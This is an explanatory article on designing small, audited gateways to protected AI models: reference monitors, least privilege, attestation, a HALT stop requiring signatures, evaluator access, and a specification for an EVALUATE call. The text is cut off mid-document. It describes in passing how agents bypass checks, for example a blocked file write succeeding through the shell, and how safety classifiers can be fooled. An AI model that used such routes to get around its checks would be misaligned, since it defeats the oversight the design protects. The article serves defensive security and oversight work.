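# Minimal audited interfaces to protected AI systems

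## What a minimal audited interface is

A minimal audited interface is a small, fixed set of requests outsiders can make to an AI system that its developer runs on its own machines. The developer publishes the list of accepted requests and checks every incoming request against it. Auditors can examine these checks and the resulting records.

Computer security engineers developed the checking mechanism in the 1970s for machines that many users shared. The reason for putting one in front of a model comes from AI governance. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how developers can offer controlled, arm's-length interactions with an AI system instead of releasing it openly. Open release means publishing the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, or train it further until they no longer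 work. Structured access is therefore meant both to restrict how people use the system and to stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. *Policy Approaches*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), later described a structured access regime as one that determines who can perform specific tasks, such as inference (running the model) and fine-tuning (training it further).

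### One request, there and back

The example gateway is an invented system with five calls: GENERATE returns text, CLASSIFY returns a label, EVALUATE runs a fixed test, ATTEST returns evidence of which program is running, and HALT stops the model. A publishing firm wants a summary of a contract. Its software sends a GENERATE request containing the contract, an instruction, a limit on the length of the answer, and a credential (a secret string that identifies the firm).

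1. The request reaches the gateway, the component that receives every outside call. No other machine offers outsiders a route to the model.
2. The gateway identifies the firm from the credential and looks up its permissions. The firm may use GENERATE and CLASSIFY. Had it sent HALT, the request would have ended here.
3. The gateway compares the request with the specification of GENERATE, which allows one text of at most 50,000 characters and one whole number between 1 and 1,000. A request with an extra field, for instance one asking for the output filter to be off, fails because the specification contains no such field.
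4. The gateway passes the text to the protected core. An input filter examines it, the model writes a summary, and an output filter examines the summary.
5. The gateway confirms that the reply holds a text and a status code and nothing else, records the caller, the time, the call and the outcome, and sends the reply.

The protected core consists of the model weights, the safeguards around the model, and the functions that change or stop them. The firm is an untrusted caller, meaning a person or program outside the core whose requests may be hostile. Even an honest firm is untrusted, because requests from a thief with its credential would look exactly like its own. GENERATE is an entry point, a call that an untrusted caller may make, with fixed inputs, outputs and conditions.

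Suppose that an employee of the developer later raises the firm's limit from 1,000 to 2,000. The employee makes that change through the management interface, a separate set of calls that operators use to configure the gateway and the core. These calls are kept separate because a caller who could reach them could write its own permissions, and any request it made would then pass every check in the list above.

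The arrangement is old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described a "protected subsystem", a collection of programs and data in which only the subsystem's own programs can access the data directly, and outsiders can call those programs only at specified entry points. They pictured protection in general as a wall around the object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

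### The reference monitor

The standard requirements for the guard come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson thought the defences against outside intruders were largely adequate, and that the unsolved problem was the malicious user, who has legitimate access and uses it to attack the system. A hostile customer of an AI service is in the same position.

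Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, most of them with unrestricted privilege. The system was secure only if every part was correct, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to show that every part was. He proposed concentrating the checking in one place, a reference monitor. It checks every reference that a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user may do, including whether the user may read, write or both. Anderson required the mechanism that implements the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

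In the example gateway, the "reference" is a call to the core, and each condition is especially important because the protected system is a model.

Constant invocation means that every use of a core function goes through the check that the interface specification requires. A use that skips the check is a bypass. One unchecked path to the weight file can permanently undo the interface, because a developer can cancel a stolen credential but not a stolen copy of the weights. Smaller gaps are easier to create. For example, an engineering team might connect a partner's overnight jobs directly to the model for speed, and those jobs would then skip the gateway's checks.

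Bypasses arise easily in current AI agents. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three products in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. They found that the access checks were inside individual tools, with no common check beneath them. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell, the tool that runs general commands, because nothing required the write to pass through the file tool's check.

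The gateway's decisions about permission belong in ordinary program code outside the model. A safeguard written into the model's prompt ("never reveal the following") is not tamper-resistant, because it sits in the same stream of text as the caller's words and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in the prompt satisfy none of Anderson's three conditions. The code that decides whether a request may pass can also be short enough to check line by line, whereas nobody can read billions of weights that way and certify what they will do.

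*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a design that can be compared with the three conditions. Its monitor, ARM, is a proxy between a language model and the server that runs the model's tools. ARM runs as a separate process, so the model cannot edit ARM's rules. It applies four layers of fixed, deterministic checks, each of which engineers can test alone, and a refusal from any layer blocks the call. The claim that every tool call passes through ARM is weaker than the claims for the other two conditions, because it holds only if the tools are deployed with no other route to them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) says more generally that complete mediation and the exclusion of alternative paths "remain deployment assumptions". An auditor can judge whether the gateway is small and correct from its code alone, but has to inspect the servers, network routes and accounts around it to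 judge whether it is always invoked.

### Economy, least privilege, complete mediation

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of these principles matter most in a gateway.

*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible. Unlike a fault that blocks legitimate users, a fault that opens an unwanted access path draws no complaints, because normal users do not try improper paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little code. Such faults are even harder to notice when the protected system is a model, because its output varies from one request to the next and a reply that exposes something through a faulty check can look like any other reply.

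*Least privilege* gives each program and user only the powers the job requires. The gateway must be able to send text to the model, but it doesn't need to read the weight file. An attacker who takes over such a gateway can submit prompts but cannot copy the model. For callers, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate token for each application and model access limited to the minimum necessary. Least privilege also shortens audits because, when a power is misused, investigators need to examine only the few programs that have it.

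*Complete mediation* requires a check of authority on every access to every object. It overlaps with Anderson's "always invoked" and explicitly covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers forget. If the model crashes, restarts and begins to answer ten seconds before its output filter has loaded, the system is unprotected for those ten seconds, although no attacker has done anything. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the example gateway stores "this firm may use GENERATE" for an hour and the developer withdraws the permission after five minutes, the firm keeps its access for another fifty-five minutes.

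They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, that part of the design needs a careful review, which may show that the violation is harmless.

### What a distant caller can verify

So far the publishing firm has to take the developer's word for this. A promise that the gateway keeps no copy of the contract, for example, depends on the gateway program, the operating system, which can read the program's memory, any virtualisation software underneath, and the processor. The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Here it includes millions of lines of code that the firm will never see.

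An enclave is a hardware-isolated region whose contents the host's operating system is not supposed to read or change. Running the gateway's program in an enclave makes the trusted computing base smaller. An administrator with full control of the host machine would see encrypted traffic but not the contract. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the code on the trusted path of one such relay to 851 lines.

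Isolation alone does not show the firm which program is inside the enclave. The platform therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact program image loaded into the enclave. Adding even one line that saves each contract to disk would change the measurement. Remote attestation sends the measurement to the firm in a statement signed by the hardware. The firm's software sends the contract only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the one it expects. This software is also part of the trusted computing base, because an error in its checks could lead it to accept the wrong program.

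Attestation establishes which code is running but not whether that code is good. A gateway written to save every contract can still produce a valid attestation. Xie and colleagues point out that a measurement identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and that others can rebuild into the same image. Developers can publish approved versions in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which nobody can later hide or replace an entry without detection.

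A call can also leak information through a side channel, meaning its timing, size or another by-product separate from its stated output. If the example gateway refuses a request in a tenth of a second but takes four seconds to write a summary, anyone watching the encrypted connection can tell refusals from answers without decrypting it.

### A small number of calls and a narrow interface

Fewer entry points leave less code to check. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." For the third of its five security levels, meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, the report recommends that code that touches the weights offer only simple forms of access and contain as little external code as possible.

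An interface with fewer entry points also allows fewer sequences of calls, which matters whenever one call changes something that a later call relies on. With *n* entry points there are *n*<sup>k</sup> possible sequences of *k* calls, so five entry points give 125 sequences of three calls, and fifty give 125,000. A team can reason through 125 sequences one at a time, but 125,000 require automated testing, which will probably miss some unexpected behavior.

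The number of entry points, however, does not measure what each call can do. An interface with fifty entry points that each offer ten settings allows 500 different requests, and a tester can try every one. An interface whose only entry point, RUN, executes whatever command the caller types has the lowest possible count but protects nothing. A command of just twenty printable characters can take about 3.6 × 10<sup>39</sup> forms, including some that read the weight file or switch off a filter. The shell in Li and colleagues' experiments was a similarly broad call, and it made the narrow ones beside it irrelevant.

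GENERATE also accepts free text, so the variety of inputs cannot be the whole test. RUN executes the text as an instruction to the machine, while GENERATE passes it to the model as material, and the only permitted result is more text. An entry point is narrow when a reviewer can list, from its specification, every core function it can trigger and every kind of data it can return. GENERATE would stop being narrow if someone gave its model a tool for running commands, even though its name, its fields and the count of five would stay the same.

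A small program can fail in the same way as a short list of calls. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four agent programs, including one they chose for its deliberately lean code. They grant that lean code may be easier to audit. Yet all four programs, the lean one included, enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so nothing isolated the access checks from that code.

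### Permitted requests and unsafe answers

The interface determines which callers can make which requests, but it does not make the model's answer to a permitted request safe. The publishing firm's summary may omit the penalty clause. Another customer, with a valid credential and a well-formed GENERATE request, may get the model to explain something dangerous. In both cases the gateway has worked correctly, because a reference monitor enforces whatever policy its owners give it, and the policy here was "text in, text out".

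Judging content is the job of safeguards inside the core, such as a classifier that screens the model's replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that nearly all frontier systems use this kind of monitoring and intervention, and that the monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. Anderson had earlier described a similar limit for his own machines. He wrote that confining users to fixed transactions takes away most of their tools, and that the threat is then "reduced but unfortunately not eliminated", since a user can still probe the permitted transactions for flaws. A sound gateway can ensure that the classifier runs on every request and that a record of the exchange survives. A caller who fools the classifier then gets an answer it should have blocked, but does not get the weights.

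## Choosing which functions outside callers may reach

The core of an AI system includes many functions that customers don't need, such as those engineers use to train the model, adjust its filters, read its internal states and restart it. The developer should decide before launch which functions outside callers may trigger, because customers build programs on whatever calls are available, and withdrawing a call later breaks those programs.

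### Listing and sorting the functions

The team starts by listing every function of the core. It should take the list from the code and the running machines, because documentation tends to omit debugging commands, start-up options and scheduled jobs. It then sorts the functions by effect:

- producing output, such as text or a label
- disclosing internals, such as token probabilities (the model's numerical preference for each possible next word fragment) or activations (the numbers passing between its layers as it works)
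- changing behaviour, through fine-tuning or safeguard settings
- stopping or restoring the system
- producing evidence, such as test scores, logs and attestations

The developer can reverse a change in the system's behaviour if somebody notices it and an unaltered copy exists. But once a caller has saved the system's internals, the developer cannot take them back, just as it cannot take back stolen weights.

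A function's name does not reliably indicate its effect. "Export log" sounds like a way to produce evidence, but it also discloses other customers' texts if the log contains them. The team can split such a function in two or treat it according to its more dangerous effect. The test for a change in behaviour is whether the effect lasts after the call ends. An instruction to answer in French alters one reply, whereas fine-tuning on French text alters every later reply from that model.

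### Omit, expose, narrow or move

For each function the developer has four choices.

Omitting a function is the safest choice, since absent code needs no review and has no faults. The team has to remove the function from the program that serves outsiders, because if it is only left undocumented, outsiders can still call it through an entry point that has no specification. The drawback is that people with a real need for the function may build their own route to the core, as the engineers did for the partner's overnight jobs described earlier.

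Exposing a function makes sense when callers need its full result and the developer can tolerate the worst use that the safeguards would miss. Some developers accept considerable risk. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers alter the model without receiving its weights. The paper also cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety measures.

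The developer can also replace a function with a narrower one that returns only the answer the caller needs. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Applicants want proof that the agency applied its declared scoring rules, but anyone who obtained the detailed rules could write proposals to suit them. Bicakci's design produces a signed record for each proposal, containing hashes of the submission, a measurement of the model and rules, and the resulting evaluation. An auditor can check the measurement against the approved one without revealing the rules to the applicant.

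The developer has to write new code for a narrower function, and may have to write another function to answer a new question. A narrower function can also disclose more than it appears to. Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. A small subset of the weights reveals little, but the products of weights and activations may let a caller reconstruct the weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a caller could calculate from a function's outputs.

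Finally, the developer can move the function to the management interface. This suits functions that operators need and outsiders don't. The risk remains, though, because each added function lets an attacker who reaches that interface do more.

The team can settle most cases by asking these questions in order:

1. Does anyone outside need the result? If not, omit the function, or move it to the management interface if operators need it.
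2. What exactly do outsiders want to know, and could a narrower function tell them? If so, build that one.
3. If only the full function will do, is its worst likely use tolerable? If so, expose it.
4. If not, omit the call and meet the need in another way, such as a supervised visit.

### The example gateway

The invented core behind the example gateway has twelve functions, far fewer than a real system would have. The developer has applied the four questions to each function.

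| Function of the core | Effect | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | Output | Expose | GENERATE |
| Label text | Output | Expose | CLASSIFY |
| Return token probabilities | Internals | Narrow | The label from CLASSIFY |
| Return activations | Internals | Omit | None |
| Fine-tune the model | Behaviour | Move | Management interface |
| Change safeguard settings | Behaviour | Move | Management interface |
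| Stop service | Stopping | Expose | HALT |
| Restart or restore a version | Restoring | Move | Management interface |
| Register a test set | Evidence | Move | Management interface |
| Return each test answer | Evidence | Narrow | EVALUATE |
| Export request logs | Evidence | Move | Management interface |
| Sign a statement of the running code | Evidence | Expose | ATTEST |

GENERATE takes text and returns text, always with the safeguards on.

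CLASSIFY returns one of four labels: allowed, restricted, prohibited or unclear. The publishing firm uses it to sort readers' comments, and its engineers would like a confidence figure with each label, which token probabilities would supply. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that these probabilities would also let evaluators estimate directly how often a model gives a certain answer, instead of asking the same question many times. But they can also reveal details of the model's architecture, so the gateway withholds them. The firm mainly wants to know which comments a person should read, and it can use the label "unclear" to find them.

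EVALUATE takes the name of a registered test set and returns a total score, such as 183 out of 200. Operators register each set through the management interface after reading its questions. Callers never see the model's replies, so the developer can let registered tests run with the output filter off, which would be too dangerous in GENERATE. The gateway also withholds the result for each question, because a caller testing a list of hostile prompts could use those results to pick out the ones that work. Even the total reveals some information, so the call's specification has to limit how much.

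The caller sends ATTEST a new number with each request, and ATTEST returns a signed statement containing that number and a measurement of the running code. Without the number, a gateway running altered code could return a genuine statement saved before the change. The caller therefore has to check the number as well as the signature and the measurement, as Bicakci explains.

A developer that leaves out fine-tuning may lose customers to competitors, such as a law firm that wants a model trained on its own contracts. The developer's staff can train a version for the firm through the management interface and test it before anyone uses it, but this is slower and more expensive than a self-service call. Outside auditors cannot fetch logs whenever they like, so an operator has to export the logs for them and remove other customers' texts.

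### HALT, a hard case

HALT is an entry point because outsiders may need to stop the model when the developer's staff cannot or will not. If no one but the developer's operators ever needed to stop it, HALT would belong in the management interface.

If a stop function is too easy to call, attackers can use it for denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to its users. An extortionist who could call HALT freely could cut off every customer with one message, and if a hospital relied on the model, the outage could harm patients. But a stop that needs six approvals may come too late.

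The gateway therefore accepts only orders with a digital signature, which the holder of a secret key can produce and the gateway can verify. Each order expires after a few minutes so that nobody can reuse an old one. The developer still has to decide how many signatures to require.

Suppose five people hold keys: three of the developer's staff, one employee of the company that owns the data centre, and one official at a public regulator. Suppose also that a thief has a 2% chance of obtaining each key within a year, that each holder has a 10% chance of being out of reach at any moment, and that all these events are independent. The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic shows the trade-off between the risk of theft and the risk that key holders are unavailable.

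| Signatures required | Thief able to stop service within a year | Holders unable to stop service at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| The only key in existence | 2% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| All 5 | Under 0.000001% | 41% |

The 0.046%, for example, is the chance that at most one of the five holders is in reach: 0.1<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.00046.

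A single key does poorly both at keeping a thief from using the stop and at ensuring that somebody can stop the model when needed. Giving five people keys that each work alone almost guarantees that somebody can stop the model, but gives a thief five keys to try to steal. Requiring two of the five keys makes both risks much lower than with a single key. Requiring three lowers the risk from theft further, but makes the stop about nineteen times as likely to fail when needed as requiring two does.

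Real events are seldom independent. One deceptive email may let an attacker steal three keys from the same office, and the network failure that causes an emergency may also cut off the people who could end it. Both risks are reasons to spread the keys across organisations. The number of signatures required also determines who can overrule whom. If two are enough, the data-centre company and the regulator can stop the model against the developer's wishes, but if three are required, they also need a member of the developer's staff.

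The gateway can check two ordinary signatures one after the other, so the record shows who signed. Alternatively, cryptographers can divide one key into shares, so that any two holders together produce a single signature. This keeps the gateway's check shorter, but in the usual schemes the signature does not reveal which holders took part. The example gateway uses ordinary signatures because investigators will want to know who gave the order.

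A compromise would let one signature suspend service for fifteen minutes and require a second to extend the suspension. A thief with one key could then cause only a short outage, provided that each key worked only once before operators had to renew it. This design would need a timer and a record of used keys, which add code for reviewers to check. The example gateway keeps the simpler rule of two signatures out of five.

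Outside callers cannot restart the model, because anyone who could restart it could undo a justified stop. A delay in restarting also usually does less harm than a delay in stopping.

### How much an evaluator needs to see

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, have the strongest case for more access than the example gateway gives them. The gateway gives them black-box access, which means they choose inputs and see only the outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in one number would change the output) and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

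Some researchers argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there are none. If one prompt in a million triggers a dangerous reply, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts have about a 1% chance of finding it. An evaluator with access to gradients can search for such prompts systematically.

White-box access can also give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator might worry that the model changes its answers when users say they are conservative or liberal. Black-box tests can only provide more examples of the model's answers. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence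 that the model does not pander in this way.

Their other objections apply to the example gateway. An evaluator who receives a refusal from GENERATE cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused, and so doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed. With EVALUATE, operators read the questions before registering a test set, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

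Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box access more favourably. They consider it the minimum needed for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. It also works regardless of the system's internal design and carries less risk than deeper access. They leave open when an audit needs deeper access, so their position is compatible with Casper and colleagues'.

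Developers cite theft and misuse as their main objections. Charnock and colleagues detail these risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety classifiers learns how to defeat them, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Some developers have also disputed the benefit. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

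There is good evidence that deeper access finds more faults. Casper and colleagues note that researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also means that a black-box evaluator can get some of their benefit by using open models. The evidence about the danger of leaks is weaker. Charnock and colleagues themselves consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can probably reduce the risk.

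Both groups propose ways to give evaluators more access without handing over the weights. In one, evaluators use an interface to run white-box methods on the developer's servers. In another, they practise on a mock model, and the developer then runs their finished tests on the real one. In a third, they work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues also propose accounts that expire automatically and logs of every operation.

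The first of these proposals is the hardest to fit into a minimal interface. A call that runs any analysis an evaluator writes would be as broad as the RUN call discussed earlier, even if it never returned the weights. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Until somebody does, the developer has good reason to keep such a call off the customer gateway and to give evaluators a separate, supervised environment.

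Giving evaluators more calls helps only if they have time to use them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

### A middle way and its price

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype for cases in which the developer will not reveal the model and the auditor will not reveal the test. The prototype runs inside an enclave and serves the purposes of both EVALUATE and ATTEST.

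The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. The enclave starts and proves through attestation that it is running an approved program. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test program from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It releases only one combined result, which it publishes in a transparency log with a signed statement tying the result to hashes of the model and the test. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they receive a statement linking each answer to the tested model.

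This arrangement removes one weakness of the example gateway's EVALUATE, because the developer never sees the questions and cannot train the model to pass them. But the developer also cannot read the test program that will run beside its weights, so it now relies on the regulator's review and the small size of the result to prevent a leak.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design by running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising, and toxic replies. The enclaves lacked graphics processors, the chips that normally run language models, so the model ran on slower general-purpose processors. They also compressed the model's weights to four bits each so that it would fit in memory.

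The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor outside an enclave. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. By these prices, the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same cores without it and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report a multiple of 21.7 over the graphics processor, which matches the $2.61 price without an enclave. They expect graphics processors with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not measure this.

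Compression also affected what the audit tested. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor, although that version also had a different input length limit. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike, and a fault that appears only in the full model would matter most for a safety audit.

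Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker. The enclave-capable graphics processors that Schnabl and colleagues considered could not run one model together, so the model had to fit on a single chip. The design also does little to settle the dispute over depth, since the three tests scored only the model's replies. A test program running beside the weights could in principle examine activations and still release only a score. That would answer part of the objection from Casper and colleagues, but the prototype did not try it.

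### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, two leading developers promised much deeper access. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models from inside, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

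Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as working inside the company with access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic named Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, to lead the work, and said that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

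No gateway could offer all of this, because conversations and decisions are not functions of the core. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's internal systems, so accounts, logs and contracts have to constrain them as narrow entry points constrain outsiders. Disagreements in the following weeks were largely about those contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions.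 OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. This goes far beyond black-box access and includes much of what Casper and colleagues had asked for.

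Each agreement is narrower than the list suggests. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and METR's initial assessment covers a single large training run, according to terms quoted in thezvi's newsletter commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to staff not yet on the approved list,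 and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Some have an ordinary security rationale, since the principle of least privilege would also restrict an evaluator to the systems the assessment needs. That rationale is weaker for the list of approved staff, because an evaluator cannot copy the weights by talking to an engineer, but may learn which systems to ask for. Apollo did secure some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

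## Specifying each entry point

The developer writes a specification for each entry point, stating what the call accepts, does and returns. A brief description, such as "EVALUATE takes the name of a test set and returns a total score", is enough to decide whether outsiders should have the call, but a programmer building it would still have to choose whether a set may contain a single question, what the caller receives when a run fails, and whether one customer may run another's tests. Two programmers would probably choose differently, and without a specification an auditor could not show that either was wrong.

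A complete specification covers:

- the caller's identity and permission
- the type, length and range of every field
- the conditions that must hold before the call, and the order in which calls may come
- the call's effect on stored data
- the output and the errors
- the rate limit and the log record

The final rule for each entry point refuses any request that the earlier rules don't permit. The rules list permitted requests because a team can finish that list. It could never finish listing the requests to forbid, and an attacker needs only one that the team overlooked.

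### The specification of EVALUATE

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Caller and permission | The credential belongs to a known caller, who may use EVALUATE and the named test set. |
| Input | One field, "set": 1 to 40 lower-case letters, digits or hyphens. |
| Preconditions | Operators have registered the set, which has 200 to 1,000 questions and an answer key. The model and all its filters have loaded. |
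| Order of calls | A caller may have one run in progress. After HALT, no run starts until operators restart the service. |
| Processing | The model answers each question once, in at most 200 tokens, with random word choice switched off. The output filter is off for these answers only. |
| Effect on state | The caller's daily count rises by one on acceptance, and the log gains a record. Nothing else changes. |
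| Output | The status OK and a score, which is a whole number from 0 to 100: the percentage of correct answers, with halves rounded up. |
| Errors | REFUSED: unknown caller, no permission, or a set this caller may not use, whether or not it exists. INVALID: wrong format. LIMIT: daily count used up, or a run in progress. UNAVAILABLE: service starting or halted, or a hardware fault. No error carries further text. |
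| Reply time | At once if the gateway does not accept the request, otherwise exactly 20 minutes after acceptance. |
| Limit | Ten accepted requests per caller per day, counted exactly. |
| Log record | Time, caller, call, set, model version, status and score, but no questions or answers. |
| Everything else | The gateway refuses it without contacting the core. |

A result of 183 out of 200 is 91.5%, so the caller receives 92. A set must have at least 200 questions because the total for a one-question set would be the result for that question. The limit of 200 tokens per answer ensures that even the longest run ends within 20 minutes. Without it, a very long answer could produce an error instead of a score, and the caller would learn something about the question that prompted it. The daily count rises when a request is accepted, so that a caller cannot avoid the daily limit by disconnecting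 before the reply.

### What NIST asks of API definitions

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) sets out the advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the guidelines as Special Publication 800-228 and updated them in March 2026. An application programming interface (API) is a set of calls that one program offers to others, so the example gateway's five entry points form an API.

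The basic recommendations, which every organisation should adopt immediately, begin with a written specification for every API. The specification may start as internal wiki pages, but the team should later move it to an interface definition language, a machine-readable notation such as OpenAPI. Each call needs a schema that formally describes the fields in its requests and responses, with guidance on permitted values. The organisation should also keep an inventory of all its APIs, with an owner for each, and plan how to retire old versions.

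The advanced recommendations add value ranges that software can enforce and labels on each field. One label shows whether the field is public or internal, or which permission a caller needs to see it. Another marks sensitive content such as health or payment data. Suppose a programmer adds a field to EVALUATE's reply that lists the failed questions, to help with debugging. If the field is labelled "internal", the gateway can remove it from every reply to an outsider. Chandramouli and Butcher leave each organisation to weigh the advanced measures against its risks, partly because inspecting every message takes processing time. The example gateway has only five calls and a model to protect, so its developer should adopt these measures from the start.

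Some of their rules for running systems also affect what the specification must contain. They recommend placing validation after the identity and permission checks, as the example gateway does, because validation messages can disclose information. An error such as "name already in use" reveals that somebody else has used that name. Different codes for "not found" and "permission denied" let a caller discover which items exist, so EVALUATE returns REFUSED in both cases.

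Chandramouli and Butcher also distinguish rate limits from quotas. A rate limit protects the machines from overload, covers a short period and need not be exact. A quota caps use over a longer period, usually for billing, and must be exact. EVALUATE's limit of ten calls a day works as a quota, though it isn't for billing. Each call discloses something, so an eleventh would exceed the limit on disclosure even if the machines were idle.

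Besides rules for validating each request, the specification needs rules about the system as a whole. Chandramouli and Butcher warn of attacks built from a sequence of requests that each pass every validation test.

### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that must stay true no matter which requests arrive or in what order. In the notation below, *s* and *t* are two possible versions of the system that receive the same requests and differ only in their secrets: the questions, the answer key, the weights and the model's answers. The arrow ⟹ means "implies", and a prime marks a value after the call.

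| Invariant of EVALUATE | Notation |
|---|---|
| No reply depends on a test question or the model's answer to it, except through the rounded total. | score(*s*) = score(*t*) ⟹ reply(*s*) = reply(*t*) |
| A run leaves the weights, the safeguards and the test set unchanged. | core′ = core |
| Every GENERATE reply passes the output filter, even during an EVALUATE run. | sent(*g*) ⟹ filtered(*g*) |
| No caller *c* has more than ten accepted requests on any day *d*. | count(*c*, *d*) ≤ 10 |
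| No reply leaves before the log holds its record. | sent(*r*) ⟹ logged(*r*) |
| Only requests *r* in the specified set *S* reach the core. | forwarded(*r*) ⟹ *r* ∈ *S* |

The invariant about GENERATE belongs here because EVALUATE could break it. Someone who specified each call separately might omit it.

### Counting what a reply can disclose

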